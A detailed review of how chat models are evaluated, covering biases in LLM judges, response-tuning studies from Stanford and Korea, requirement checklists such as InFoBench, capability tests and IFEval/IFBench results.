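I don't think this casts much doubt on the Stanford result. A response-tuned model has no training that would teach it to confuse a judge, and the chess-tuned Llama model, which also ignored nearly every request, won only about 2% of its comparisons. The attack does show that a high win rate alone doesn't prove a model answered the questions, but reading a sample of the responses would settle that quickly.

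### Chat benchmarks in use in 2026

Researchers and toolkits still use benchmarks from 2023 and 2024, often with old judges. EvalScope's version of AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 Turbo judge from November 2023 by default and doesn't support length control. A researcher who repeats the Stanford experiment with this toolkit would therefore get a raw win rate, which isn't directly comparable with the published 43%.

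MT-Bench remains common in research on judges. Zhu and colleagues used it in 2026, as did *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), which lists AlpacaEval and MT-Bench among the major benchmarks that depend on automatic judges. Zhu and colleagues also used a more specialised benchmark, MindEval, which has 50 simulated conversations about mental health. Four of their five judges ranked the models identically on it.

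The strongest current models score too close to the maximum on MT-Bench to compare them well. When Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, it gave Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 average scores between 9.6 and 9.9 out of 10. Small models like those in the response-tuning studies score lower, which leaves more room for differences between them. The same judge gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 an average of 7.2.

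These examples show that the older benchmarks are still available and that researchers still use them to study judges, but not how many developers rely on them when building a new chat model.

### Answer order

Older judges often preferred whichever answer came first. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested whether this is still true. They gave seven judges 439 pairs of answers, swapped the order, and counted how many verdicts changed. Since a verdict may also change when the same prompt is repeated, they subtracted the changes that occurred without a swap.

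Swapping changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond this level for the five judges from 2026, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Of the two judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, one changed 21 verdicts in 100 and the other changed 37.

Soumik reports a much smaller position bias for GPT-4o. Five judges in that study compared 50 pairs of identical responses, and none favoured one position by more than 4 percentage points. But a judge can easily call identical responses a tie. Lukassen and colleagues used different responses and required a winner, which is closer to what AlpacaEval does.

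Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, found larger effects in slightly older models. Moving the better response from first to second place reversed 8% to 25% of the correct verdicts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi-K2. Some of these reversals may be random, because the researchers didn't subtract the changes that would have occurred if they had repeated the test with the responses in the same order.

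AlpacaEval shows the two answers in random order, so the judge's position bias doesn't favour either model, but it can still pull the result towards 50%. Suppose the judge picks the first answer on 20% of prompts regardless of quality. Each model is first about half the time, so it wins about half of those prompts. A model that would win 40% without this bias would then get 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 50%, or 42%.

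### Formatting and length

Soumik found a stronger bias towards formatting. The judges compared pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and lists. Each score below is the share of pairs where the judge chose the markdown response minus the share where it chose the plain one. The last column gives the same kind of score for responses padded with extra words but no new facts.

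| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for padding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

To check whether markdown is easier to read, two people compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. The human sample is very small, but the gap between the people and most of the judges is large.

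A judge with this bias may also choose a worse answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues removed attractive formatting from the better of two responses and added it to the worse one. The same four judges then reversed 12% to 22% of their correct verdicts.

Judges now differ a good deal in their bias towards length. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 judges penalised padding, while GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. An emotional tone or an invented citation could still change the newer judges' verdicts. A replication with a 2026 judge might therefore get a different win rate for the same responses, even if the judge were more accurate overall.

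### The judge's own family

A judge may also favour its own answers, or those of related models. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same AlpacaEval comparisons, all against GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral Large's win rate was 45.5% when it judged itself, 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus was. Self-preference may not explain the whole gap, because Mistral Large also gave the other models higher win rates than the other judges did. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and neither Claude 3 Opus nor Mistral Large preferred its own answers to GPT-4 Turbo's.

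The evidence from 2026 is also mixed. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen 2.5 tied for first when it judged the models itself, but the panel ranked it last. The researchers see this as consistent with self-preference. But Qwen gave all five models average scores between 7.87 and 8.02, so it may have been unable to tell them apart.

Casu and colleagues used a better design for separating the two explanations. Six models each answered 150 prompts and then scored all 900 answers. The researchers used a regression to compare each judge's scores with the other judges' average scores and estimate how much extra credit the judge gave its own answers. They report self-preference among both kinds of model they tested. However, two of the six judges marked down answers from other models of their own kind, so similarity to the judge doesn't always raise a model's score. Soumik likewise found that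 judges didn't consistently favour their own model families.

### Remedies

The most common remedy for order bias is to ask the judge twice, once with the answers in each order. Lukassen and colleagues tried this with eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Averaging the two probabilities necessarily removes any advantage from position, and it changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 points.

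Soumik kept a verdict only if the judge gave it with the responses in both orders, and otherwise recorded a tie. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, this raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On a set of harder comparisons, where one response was clearly better but the other was superficially appealing, it lowered accuracy for all five judges, by up to 11 points, because it turned correct verdicts into ties.

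With the two-order rule, Claude Sonnet 4 produced ties on 32.8% of the MT-Bench comparisons. If a study counts each tie as half a win, contradictory verdicts move the win rate towards 50% and make the two models look more alike, which matters if the study claims they are equal. A study that uses this rule should therefore report how many of its ties came from contradictory verdicts.

Better instructions for the judge can help too. Soumik had judges compare each pair of answers in both orders, with a scoring guide and a request to reason step by step. Agreement with people rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. The same prompt slightly increased Claude's preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.73, so a judge can agree with people more often and still have a strong formatting bias. Step-by-step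 reasoning alone reduced that preference to 0.49.

Using several judges helps when their biases differ. More prompts can't remove a single judge's bias, because the same bias applies to every prompt. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend rotating the judges, which requires no more verdicts than using one. But a panel still has any bias that its members share. The five judges in Soumik's study would, on average, still prefer markdown by 0.53.

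Regression can correct for a known bias without new verdicts. Dubois and colleagues note that researchers could add other features to their regression, such as whether each response contains a list. Zhou, Huang and colleagues instead trained judges on examples in which the worse response had the feature judges tend to favor, and report that this reduced the biases while largely preserving the judges' accuracy.

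### Which biases cancel between matched models

A judge's liking for some feature can favour one model only if the two models differ in that feature. We can write this in the same form as the length correction:

log-odds of a win = difference in quality + Σ (strength of a bias × difference in that feature)

The logistic function turns the log-odds into a probability. If both models use headings equally often on the same kinds of prompt, the difference in heading use is zero on average, so a judge's bias toward headings favors neither model.

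Matched models learn from the same responses, so they should share many features. If those responses are friendly and contain a lot of markdown, both models will probably pick this up. Much of a judge's preference for its own style should also cancel out in a comparison between them. An and colleagues' version of Alpaca contains responses from GPT-4, so a GPT-4 judge might favor the style of any model trained on it, but this would help the response-tuned model and its matched baseline about equally. The same judge could be biased in a comparison with a released baseline whose developer used different data.

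The judge's biases don't cancel if training without instructions changes how a model writes. An instruction-tuned model can learn that a request for a recipe gets a numbered list and a request for advice gets a few paragraphs. A response-tuned model learns only that both formats are common, so it might use lists more often, or for the wrong requests.

Suppose two models give equally good answers, but on 30% of prompts only the response-tuned model writes a list. When only one response had a list, AlpacaEval's original judge chose it 69% of the time. At that rate, with the other prompts split evenly, the response-tuned model's win rate would be 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 69%, or 55.7%. If the judge's preference for lists were as strong as Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown, the win rate would be about 61%. Either preference could hide a real shortfall of several points for the response-tuned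 model. If the instruction-tuned model wrote more of the lists, the same bias would exaggerate the shortfall.

Length control wouldn't correct this, because a list and a paragraph can be equally long. Researchers could check for this by counting how often each model uses lists and headings and recalculating the win rate on the prompts where both responses have the same format. Using human raters would probably reduce the effect but not remove it, since AlpacaEval's crowd workers also chose the response with a list 61% of the time.

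## The Korean study, which used human raters and an automatic judge

A win rate shows which of two answers a judge prefers, but not whether either is usable. An and colleagues therefore had people rate answers individually, and also had both people and GPT-4 compare them in pairs. The raters found most of the response-tuned models' answers acceptable. But for one pair of models, they rejected about four times as many answers from the response-tuned model as from its matched baseline. In GPT-4's comparisons, the response-tuned models whose averages appear below did somewhat worse than the Stanford ones.

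### Twelve matched pairs and three raters

The study used four base models, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and three datasets: Alpaca, Dolly and LIMA. Tuning each base model on each dataset, once with the instructions and once without, gives twelve matched pairs of models.

Using several datasets of very different sizes helps test whether a model has to learn from its tuning data which responses suit which instructions. If it does, leaving out the instructions should do more harm with Alpaca than with LIMA, because an instruction-tuned model has 52,000 examples to learn from in Alpaca and only about 1,000 in LIMA. If it already learned this in pretraining, dataset size should matter much less. An average over all three datasets can't separate these possibilities.

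Three undergraduates rated the models' answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. They labelled individual answers excellent, sufficient or not acceptable. They also compared answers from matched pairs of models, choosing the more helpful answer or declaring a tie. The researchers randomised the positions of the two answers.

Undergraduates can easily see that an answer is off topic or never ends. They are less likely to notice a confident factual mistake, such as the Stanford model's answer that Kentucky was named after a Colonel James Kent. If response tuning mainly made models less accurate, raters who didn't check the facts could miss much of the harm.

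The weight of the ratings also depends on how often the three raters would agree about the same answer. As with automatic judges, random mistakes usually make two models look more alike. Suppose the raters overlook one bad answer in five and wrongly reject one good answer in fifty:

observed failure rate = 0.8 × true rate + 0.02 × (1 − true rate)

Observed rates of 3% and 13% would then correspond to true rates of about 1% and 14%. The true gap would be almost 13 points instead of 10.

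Differences in strictness are harder to predict. If the strictest rater happened to see more of one model's answers, that model would look worse than it was. Without a measure of agreement, readers can't tell how much of a gap might come from the raters. They also can't tell whether a tie means the two answers were equally good or the rater found it hard to choose.

### 87% acceptable, or four times as many failures

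The raters accepted 96% of the answers from the Llama-3.1-8B model that had ordinary instruction tuning on Dolly and 87% of those from the response-tuned version. The two models look fairly similar, especially since the raters rejected nearly everything the untuned models wrote.

The share of rejected answers, however, rose from 3% to 13%, or from about 24 to about 105 answers if we apply the percentages to all 805 prompts. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this difference. With 805 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, so the gap is more than seven standard errors. (The acceptable and unacceptable shares for the instruction-tuned model add up to 99% because of rounding.)

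Both impressions are correct. Wherever the untuned Llama-3.1-8B falls in the range of 94% to 99% rejected, response tuning removed about nine-tenths of the failures that instruction tuning removed:

(94 − 13) / (94 − 3) = 89%  
(99 − 13) / (99 − 3) = 90%

This is strong evidence that most of the ability to give usable answers doesn't depend on seeing instructions during tuning. But someone choosing a model would care more about the remaining failures. If failures were independent, a person who made ten requests would have a 26% chance of getting at least one unacceptable answer from the instruction-tuned model and a 75% chance from the response-tuned model.

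Dolly and Llama-3.1-8B are only one of the twelve pairs, so the fourfold increase may not be typical. It does show how little a difference in failure rates can affect a win rate. Suppose a usable answer always beats an unacceptable one, and the two models otherwise win equally often. Then:

win rate = 50% − ½ × (response-tuned failure rate − instruction-tuned failure rate)

With failure rates of 13% and 3%, the response-tuned model would win 45% of comparisons. The result doesn't depend on how often the two models fail on the same prompts, because those prompts count as ties. A model can therefore fail four times as often as its opponent and still have a win rate that many readers would consider close to even.

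### Ratings from one to five

An and colleagues also used JustEval, in which an automatic judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and several other qualities. Lin and colleagues, whose comparison of base and tuned models was described earlier, developed JustEval. The table shows the helpfulness scores for Llama-3.1-8B with Alpaca next to the human ratings for the same base model with Dolly.

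| Measure | Untuned | Response-tuned | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers, Dolly | 94% to 99% (range for all four base models) | 13% | 3% |
| Average helpfulness score, Alpaca | 2.01 | 4.22 | 4.48 |

By this measure too, response tuning achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement:

(4.22 − 2.01) / (4.48 − 2.01) = 89%

The close match with the human ratings is partly a coincidence, since the datasets and measures differ. Still, in both results, the response-tuned model is much closer to the instruction-tuned model than to the base model.

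Ratios of these scores are a poor measure of relative helpfulness, partly because the scale starts at 1, so even a useless answer gets a point. Dividing 4.22 by 4.48 would make the response-tuned model 94% as helpful as the instruction-tuned one, but the same calculation would make the untuned model 45% as helpful, even though people rejected almost all the answers from untuned models.

The response-tuned model compares less favorably when measured by distance from the maximum score of 5. It fell short by 0.78 points on average, 50% more than the instruction-tuned model's 0.52.

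A difference of 0.26 points could arise in several ways. The response-tuned model could lose one point on about a quarter of its answers, perhaps because they contained less detail. Or about one answer in thirteen could fall from the baseline's average of 4.48 to the minimum of 1, while the rest stayed as good as the baseline's. Users would probably mind the second pattern more, because they would sometimes get nothing useful. We would need the distribution of scores to tell the two patterns apart.

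Ratings can also miss preferences when scores are near the top of the scale. A judge may give two good answers 5 points each but still choose one of them in a direct comparison. This is one reason a small gap in average ratings can occur alongside a larger gap in win rates.

### What GPT-4 preferred

In pairwise comparisons judged by GPT-4, the response-tuned Gemma-2-2B models had an average win rate of 37.6% against their matched baselines, and the Gemma-2-9B models averaged 40.0%. These models lost about 1.7 and 1.5 comparisons, respectively, for each one they won, compared with about 1.3 for the response-tuned Llama-2-7B at Stanford.

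The larger Gemma model came 2.4 points closer to its baseline than the smaller one did, but that difference is small, and two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend. The remaining gap may not disappear in much larger models.

Failures alone could produce these win rates only if they were very common. Under the simple formula above, a win rate of 40.0% requires the response-tuned model's failure rate to be 20 points higher than its opponent's, and 37.6% requires a difference of about 25 points. In the human ratings of Llama-3.1-8B on Dolly, the difference was only 10 points. If the Gemma models had a similar difference, half or more of their shortfall must have come from usable answers that GPT-4 ranked below their opponents'.

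GPT-4 may have judged some of those answers worse for poor reasons. In one example from An and colleagues, it preferred an answer because of its numbered list.

One example can't show which model gained overall, but we can estimate how large the difference in formatting would have to be. When only one answer had a list, AlpacaEval's original judge chose that answer 69% of the time, which is 19 points above an even split. Suppose the two Gemma-2-9B models gave equally good answers. To push the response-tuned model's win rate down from 50% to 40%, the instruction-tuned model would need to be the only one with a list on about 53% of prompts:

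0.53 × 19 points = 10 points

That would be a very large difference between models trained on the same responses. A judge with a stronger formatting bias could produce the same shortfall from a smaller difference. If it chose the answer with a list 88% of the time, a difference on 26% of prompts would be enough.

The bias could equally have helped the response-tuned model. The human ratings should be less affected by it because a rater who labels one answer at a time doesn't have to choose between a list and a paragraph. People may still find a neatly formatted answer more acceptable, but they are unlikely to accept an answer to the wrong question just because it is formatted as a list.

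### OLMo in the two studies

An and colleagues also tested OLMo-7B, from the same family of open models as the OLMo-7B-Feb2024 that Hewitt and colleagues used at Stanford. The response-tuned version had a win rate of 37%, compared with 43.7% in the Stanford study. The 6.7-point difference is almost four times the standard deviation between the Stanford training runs, so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain it.

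Unlike the Stanford group, An and colleagues left the user marker out of training, so it first appeared when their model was answering requests. The unfamiliar marker might make the model's answers less reliable, but testing this would require training two versions that differ only in whether training included the marker.

The opponents also differed, and a better opponent would lower the win rate even if the response-tuned models were identical. Hewitt and colleagues also chose the number of epochs separately for each method and corrected the result for length.

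Comparing OLMo with the other models in the same study is therefore more useful. In the Korean study, OLMo's 37% was close to the two Gemma models' averages of 37.6% and 40.0%. In the Stanford study, its 43.7% was close to Llama-2-7B's 43.3%. Neither study found that response tuning worked much worse for OLMo than for the other models, which fits the Stanford evidence that response tuning doesn't depend on instruction data deliberately added in pretraining.

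The gap between 37% and 43.7% still matters for claims about equal helpfulness. It suggests that the loss in helpfulness from leaving out the instructions depends on details of training and testing, and that the "about 43%" figure does not apply to response tuning in general.

### Learning when to refuse

An and colleagues also found that a model could learn from responses alone to refuse unsafe requests. However, response-tuned and instruction-tuned models differed more in refusal rates than in helpfulness, especially when the models were small.

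Refusing well is hard because the model has to refuse some requests and answer others. As with the pancake recipe, response tuning makes refusals more likely in general, and the model has to use the base model's existing knowledge to determine which requests to refuse.

In an invented example, a large and a small base model start with the following odds of refusing rather than answering. Response tuning then multiplies those odds by 10,000.

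| Model and request | Odds of refusal before tuning | Odds after tuning | Refusal rate after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, unsafe request | 1 to 1,000 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Large model, safe request | 1 to 100,000 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Small model, unsafe request | 1 to 5,000 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Small model, safe request | 1 to 50,000 | 1 to 5 | 17% |

The small model does worse on both kinds of request because it was worse at telling them apart before tuning. Adding more refusals to its training data wouldn't solve this. If its odds of refusing rose by another factor of five, it would refuse 91% of unsafe requests but also 50% of safe ones. An instruction-tuned model can learn the distinction from its training pairs, while a response-tuned model largely can't. This is one possible explanation for why the gap was larger in small models.

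Refusals can also reveal something about the missing instructions. A response that declines to help make a weapon, citing the danger, contains both the subject of the request and the rule for refusing it. In the February 2025 version of their abstract, An and colleagues wrote that the models learn "refusal conditions" from the training responses. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can apply a rule it learned from responses, but weaker evidence that it knew the rule from pretraining.

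A general helpfulness test can easily miss such differences. If only a few of its prompts are unsafe, a model could handle every unsafe one badly and its win rate would barely drop. Testing refusals properly requires both unsafe requests and harmless ones that look similar, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

### "Comparable", "approaching" and "akin to"

When An and colleagues first posted the paper in October 2024, under the title *Response Tuning*, they described the helpfulness of response-tuned models in the abstract as "comparable" to that of instruction-tuned ones. They changed "comparable" to "approaching" in the February 2025 version. In the abstract published in November 2025, they wrote that response-tuned models respond to a wide range of instructions in a way "akin to" their instruction-tuned counterparts.

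In the paper itself, they state that response tuning performs worse than instruction tuning. "Approaching" fits that statement and the results best, because it implies a gap remains. Readers could easily take "comparable" to mean "equal", and those who read only the first abstract might not expect GPT-4 to prefer the instruction-tuned Gemma models by about three to two. "Akin to" is vaguer, but it describes how the models respond and doesn't directly claim that they are equally helpful.

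The researchers' main hypothesis is that a model can develop the ability to understand and address instructions during pretraining. The most important comparison for this hypothesis is with the untuned model. People accepted 87% of the answers from the response-tuned Llama-3.1-8B but at most 6% of those from the untuned models. The response-tuned model could therefore support the hypothesis even though it failed four times as often as its matched instruction-tuned baseline. The researchers also report that their findings extend to base models that only see example responses in a prompt, with no tuning.

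## Requirement checklists and capability tests

An and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca twice, once with the instructions and once with only the responses. People accepted 99% of the instruction-tuned model's answers and 97% of the response-tuned model's. But on InFoBench, a test that uses different prompts and checks each answer against a list of requirements, the response-tuned model missed about a third more requirements than the instruction-tuned one.

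### How InFoBench scores a response

Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, split 500 prompts into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. One prompt asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative. The judge then has to say whether there are exactly ten reviews, whether each is one sentence long, and so on. The marking is strict, so a single review of two sentences earns a "no" for length. The requirement-following ratio is the share of "yes" answers:

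ratio = requirements met in all prompts / requirements in all prompts

Prompts with more requirements count for more in this ratio. The benchmark's 248 hard prompts average 6.3 requirements each and account for 69% of all requirements, while the 252 easy prompts average 2.7.

An and colleagues give an example of what the response-tuned Llama model got wrong. The prompt asked for five open-ended questions about thermodynamics for a high school physics exam, each followed by at least two keywords in brackets, separated by a semicolon. The paper prints the first two questions from each model, and the table marks them against an invented checklist.

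| Requirement | Instruction-tuned | Response-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| About thermodynamics | Yes | Yes |
| Open-ended | Yes | Yes |
| Suitable for a high school exam | Yes | Yes |
| At least two keywords per question | Yes | Yes |
| Keywords in brackets | Yes | Yes |
| Keywords after the question | Yes | No, before it |
| Semicolons between keywords | Yes | No, commas |

The response-tuned model meets five of the seven requirements, or 71%. A very strict judge might also fault the instruction-tuned model for putting its brackets just before the question mark. A teacher could use either list, but a program that expected keywords after each question, separated by semicolons, would fail on every question from the response-tuned model.

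### Ratios for four matched pairs

An and colleagues report ratios for models tuned on Alpaca:

| Base model | Untuned | Response-tuned | Instruction-tuned | Extra requirements missed without instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 35% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 16% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 25% |

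The last column compares failures. The instruction-tuned Llama model missed 23% of the requirements and the response-tuned one missed 31%, which is 35% more. Response tuning still achieved 80% to 90% of the improvement from instruction tuning, similar to its result in the human ratings.

An eight-point gap is fairly large on this benchmark. In Qin and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 scored 89.4%, only 11 points above Vicuna-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters.

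The 2,250 requirements aren't independent, because a response that ignores the prompt fails most of its requirements at once. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of about 1.3 points for each difference, which would make even Mistral's four-point gap three standard errors, but the true uncertainty is larger. Mistral's gap is the least certain of the four, though all four are in the same direction.

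The judge's mistakes probably make the gaps between models look smaller, as they do with win rates. Qin and colleagues had GPT-4 and three experts mark responses to 50 of the prompts. GPT-4 agreed with the experts' majority verdict 89% of the time and cost $19, compared with $1,416 for the experts. If GPT-4's errors were random, a measured gap of eight points would correspond to a true gap of about ten.

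The ratio also gives partial credit, but some users need every requirement met. If each prompt had six requirements and failures were independent, the instruction-tuned Llama model would meet all six on 21% of prompts (0.77⁶) and the response-tuned one on 11% (0.69⁶). In practice failures cluster, so both shares would be higher and the instruction-tuned model's relative advantage would probably be smaller.

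### Why a preference question can miss the loss

A judge choosing the more helpful of two answers must decide how much each fault matters. The judge might reasonably prefer the response-tuned model's exam questions, which also ask the student for a brief explanation and an example, and not consider the semicolons.

Qin and colleagues found that experts disagree a good deal when making such decisions. Three experts scored responses from 1 to 5, then marked the same responses with the checklists. The researchers turned both kinds of score into comparisons between pairs of models. Agreement among the experts was 0.28 for the overall scores and 0.53 for the checklists, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

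Even judges who care about details can miss them. Suppose two models are otherwise equally good, but on 20% of prompts only the response-tuned model overlooks a requirement. Its win rate would be 40% with a judge who always noticed and penalised the omission, but 47.5% with a judge who noticed it a quarter of the time.

The prompts also affect the results. An and colleagues collected their acceptability ratings on AlpacaEval's mostly short prompts, which give a model fewer details to overlook. Part of the difference between 97% acceptable and 69% of requirements met must come from the prompts, but the study can't show how much. Having people compare the two models' answers to InFoBench's prompts would separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the scoring method.

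Qin and colleagues did not score truthfulness, so a false statement lowers a model's score only if it breaks one of the requirements on the checklist. Some requirements in the easy set are also matters of opinion, such as whether a hotel questionnaire is "helpful".

### Capability tests rank the models differently

An and colleagues also gave their models six tests with fixed right answers. The scores below are percentages for Llama-3.1-8B, again tuned on Alpaca.

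| Test | Untuned | Response-tuned | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 63.4 | 56.9 | 59.8 |
| OpenbookQA (knowledge) | 33.6 | 32.2 | 37.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 60.0 | 56.2 | 55.4 |
| ARC (reasoning) | 66.3 | 60.6 | 58.5 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 55.7 | 43.6 | 51.0 |
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 80.1 | 74.9 | 75.4 |
| Average | 59.9 | 54.1 | 56.2 |

The untuned model has the highest average capability score of the three, but raters accepted only about 5% of its answers, so capability scores do not measure helpfulness.

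This is because these tests hardly require a model to behave like an assistant. In multiple-choice tests, researchers commonly calculate the probability the model assigns to each option and count the most probable one as its answer. A base model can do well at this even if it would otherwise respond to the question by writing another one. GSM8K does require the model to write a solution, but An and colleagues first gave it eight solved problems, which made the expected format clear.

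The twelve matched pairs of tuned models show the same mismatch. The response-tuned model had the higher capability average in eight pairs, but GPT-4 gave the instruction-tuned model the higher helpfulness score in all twelve. The capability results alone might suggest that leaving out the instructions made the models slightly better.

An and colleagues used these tests only to check whether response-tuned models kept the knowledge they need. The tests suit that purpose, and a large loss would be a reason to doubt that the models are as helpful as instruction-tuned ones. The response-tuned Llama model scored 7.4 points lower than its baseline in mathematics, which people with mathematical questions might well notice. But the response-tuned Mistral model trained on LIMA scored eight points higher than its baseline on the same test, so response tuning doesn't consistently lower mathematics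 scores.

### Undoing part of the tuning

İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, separated capability from helpfulness more directly. They took 18 released chat models and moved each one part of the way back towards its base model by averaging the two sets of weights:

weights = base + λ × (chat − base)

Setting λ = 1 gives the chat model, and λ = 0 gives the base model. The tests covered values of λ in steps of one eighth on 21 language tasks, with a few solved examples in each prompt. The best average score always came from a value below 1. Each best-scoring version was then evaluated on AlpacaEval by its length-controlled win rate.

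For Llama-3 8B, the best version was halfway between the base and chat models. Its task average was 61.9, compared with 58.3 for the chat model, but its AlpacaEval win rate was almost 16 points lower. The win rate fell for all 17 models they could compare, by between 0.9 and 16.6 points. They couldn't compare the eighteenth, Mixtral 8x22B, because its best version was the base model, which they did not run on AlpacaEval. They picked each λ after seeing the task scores, which slightly exaggerates the task gains but wouldn't explain the lower win rates.

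The two measures don't always move in opposite directions. For Llama-3 70B, a λ of 0.625 raised the task average by a relative 4.9% and lowered the win rate by at most 1%. Instruction tuning can also raise scores on tests with right answers. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models (2025)* compared base and instruction-tuned models on 94 tasks about real-world statistics, and the instruction-tuned model did at least as well in every family.

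The measured benefit of instruction tuning can depend on the test, because tuning sometimes makes an ability easier to observe without improving it. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested whether models could keep track of objects in a story. Instruction tuning raised OLMo 2 models' scores on open questions by up to 52.4 points. It did not improve their scores on an implicit measure of the same ability, and the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%.

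### One success in twenty tries

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* that several base models scored well above their tuned versions in mathematics. The base Llama3-70B scored 90.8% on GSM8K without solved examples in the prompt, about 33 points more than the instruction-tuned model. With eight examples, the lead shrank to four points.

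These scores say little about what a user would experience, because each model had 20 tries at every problem and one correct answer was enough. If a model has a probability p of being right on each independent try, then:

score = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰

A model that is right one time in ten would score 88%. Someone who asked it once would usually get a wrong answer.

Munjal and colleagues also started each of the base model's solutions with a different likely first token, while they sampled the instruction-tuned model's solutions at random. The first method may produce more varied attempts, which would help when only one has to succeed. They left a test with identical sampling to future work. They also found that the scores depended on the program used to mark the answers. On Math-500, a set of competition-style problems, the base Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than its tuned version with one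 marking program and 0.8 points higher with another.

Users generally want a model that answers correctly every time, not once in twenty tries. Two models with the same average can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose two models both average 80%, but one always succeeds on 80% of prompts and always fails on the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of success on every prompt. Over five tries, the first gets every answer right on 80% of prompts and the second on only about 33%. An and colleagues used greedy decoding, as the Stanford group did, so their ratios can't show whether a response-tuned model meets a requirement reliably or only in its most likely answer.

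### Requirements that a program can check

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, replaced the judge with short programs. Their test, IFEval, has 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as using no commas or writing at least 400 words. Since a program can fail a response for a trivial reason, they also report a looser score, which passes a response if any of eight versions of it meets the instruction. One version, for example, omits the first line, and another removes the bold formatting.

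Under strict marking, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions but followed every instruction in only 76.9% of prompts. Studies don't always report the same figure, so comparing models requires checking which one was used.

Newer and much smaller models do about as well. *DIAL* (2026) reports that five open models followed every instruction in 62% to 83% of prompts. With the instruction removed from the prompt, the models still satisfied it about 10% of the time, by luck or habit, so a score of 10% on this measure is no evidence that a model follows instructions.

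High IFEval scores may also reflect practice on its 25 instruction types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a test with 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Tülu-3-8B, an open chat model, scored 82.4 on IFEval but 28.9 on IFBench. In mid-2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues did not test untuned base models, which have no chat template.

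They also showed that a model can follow such instructions very well and still be almost useless. They trained models by reinforcement learning, rewarding a response only when a program confirmed that it met the stated constraints.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B after preference training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| The same model after constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
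| Qwen2.5-7B base model after constraint training | 87.8 | 53.7 | 1.1 |

The Qwen model had no instruction tuning before this training. It beat the ordinary Tülu model on both code-checked tests but won about 1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. In one example from the paper, the model was asked how a flower shop should set its prices and told to use certain keywords. It repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never answered the question.

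InFoBench is less vulnerable to this failure because its checklists include the task itself, such as whether the text is a questionnaire. Showing equal helpfulness with IFEval or IFBench requires a separate measure of answer quality. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward for general quality, the Tülu model's AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, and the model still did better than the original on both code-checked tests.

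### A model trained without instructions on IFEval

An and colleagues used InFoBench rather than either code-checked test. Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, ran IFEval on a model trained without instructions, but not by response tuning. They cut web articles in two, had an OpenAI model write a new second half for each, and trained base models to produce that second half from the first. They compared their version of Llama-3-8B with three others. In Arena Hard, the other test in the table, GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 500 difficult user questions against GPT-4's answers.

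| Training of Llama-3-8B | Arena Hard win rate | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 article continuations | 33.3% | 36.0% |
| 300,000 instruction dialogues (Magpie) | 20.6% | 38.6% |
| Magpie and preference training | 32.4% | 41.2% |
| Meta's released chat version | 20.6% | 76.1% |

The model trained on articles beat Meta's chat version by almost 13 points on Arena Hard but scored less than half as high on IFEval. A researcher who ran only Arena Hard could have concluded that training on instructions was unnecessary.

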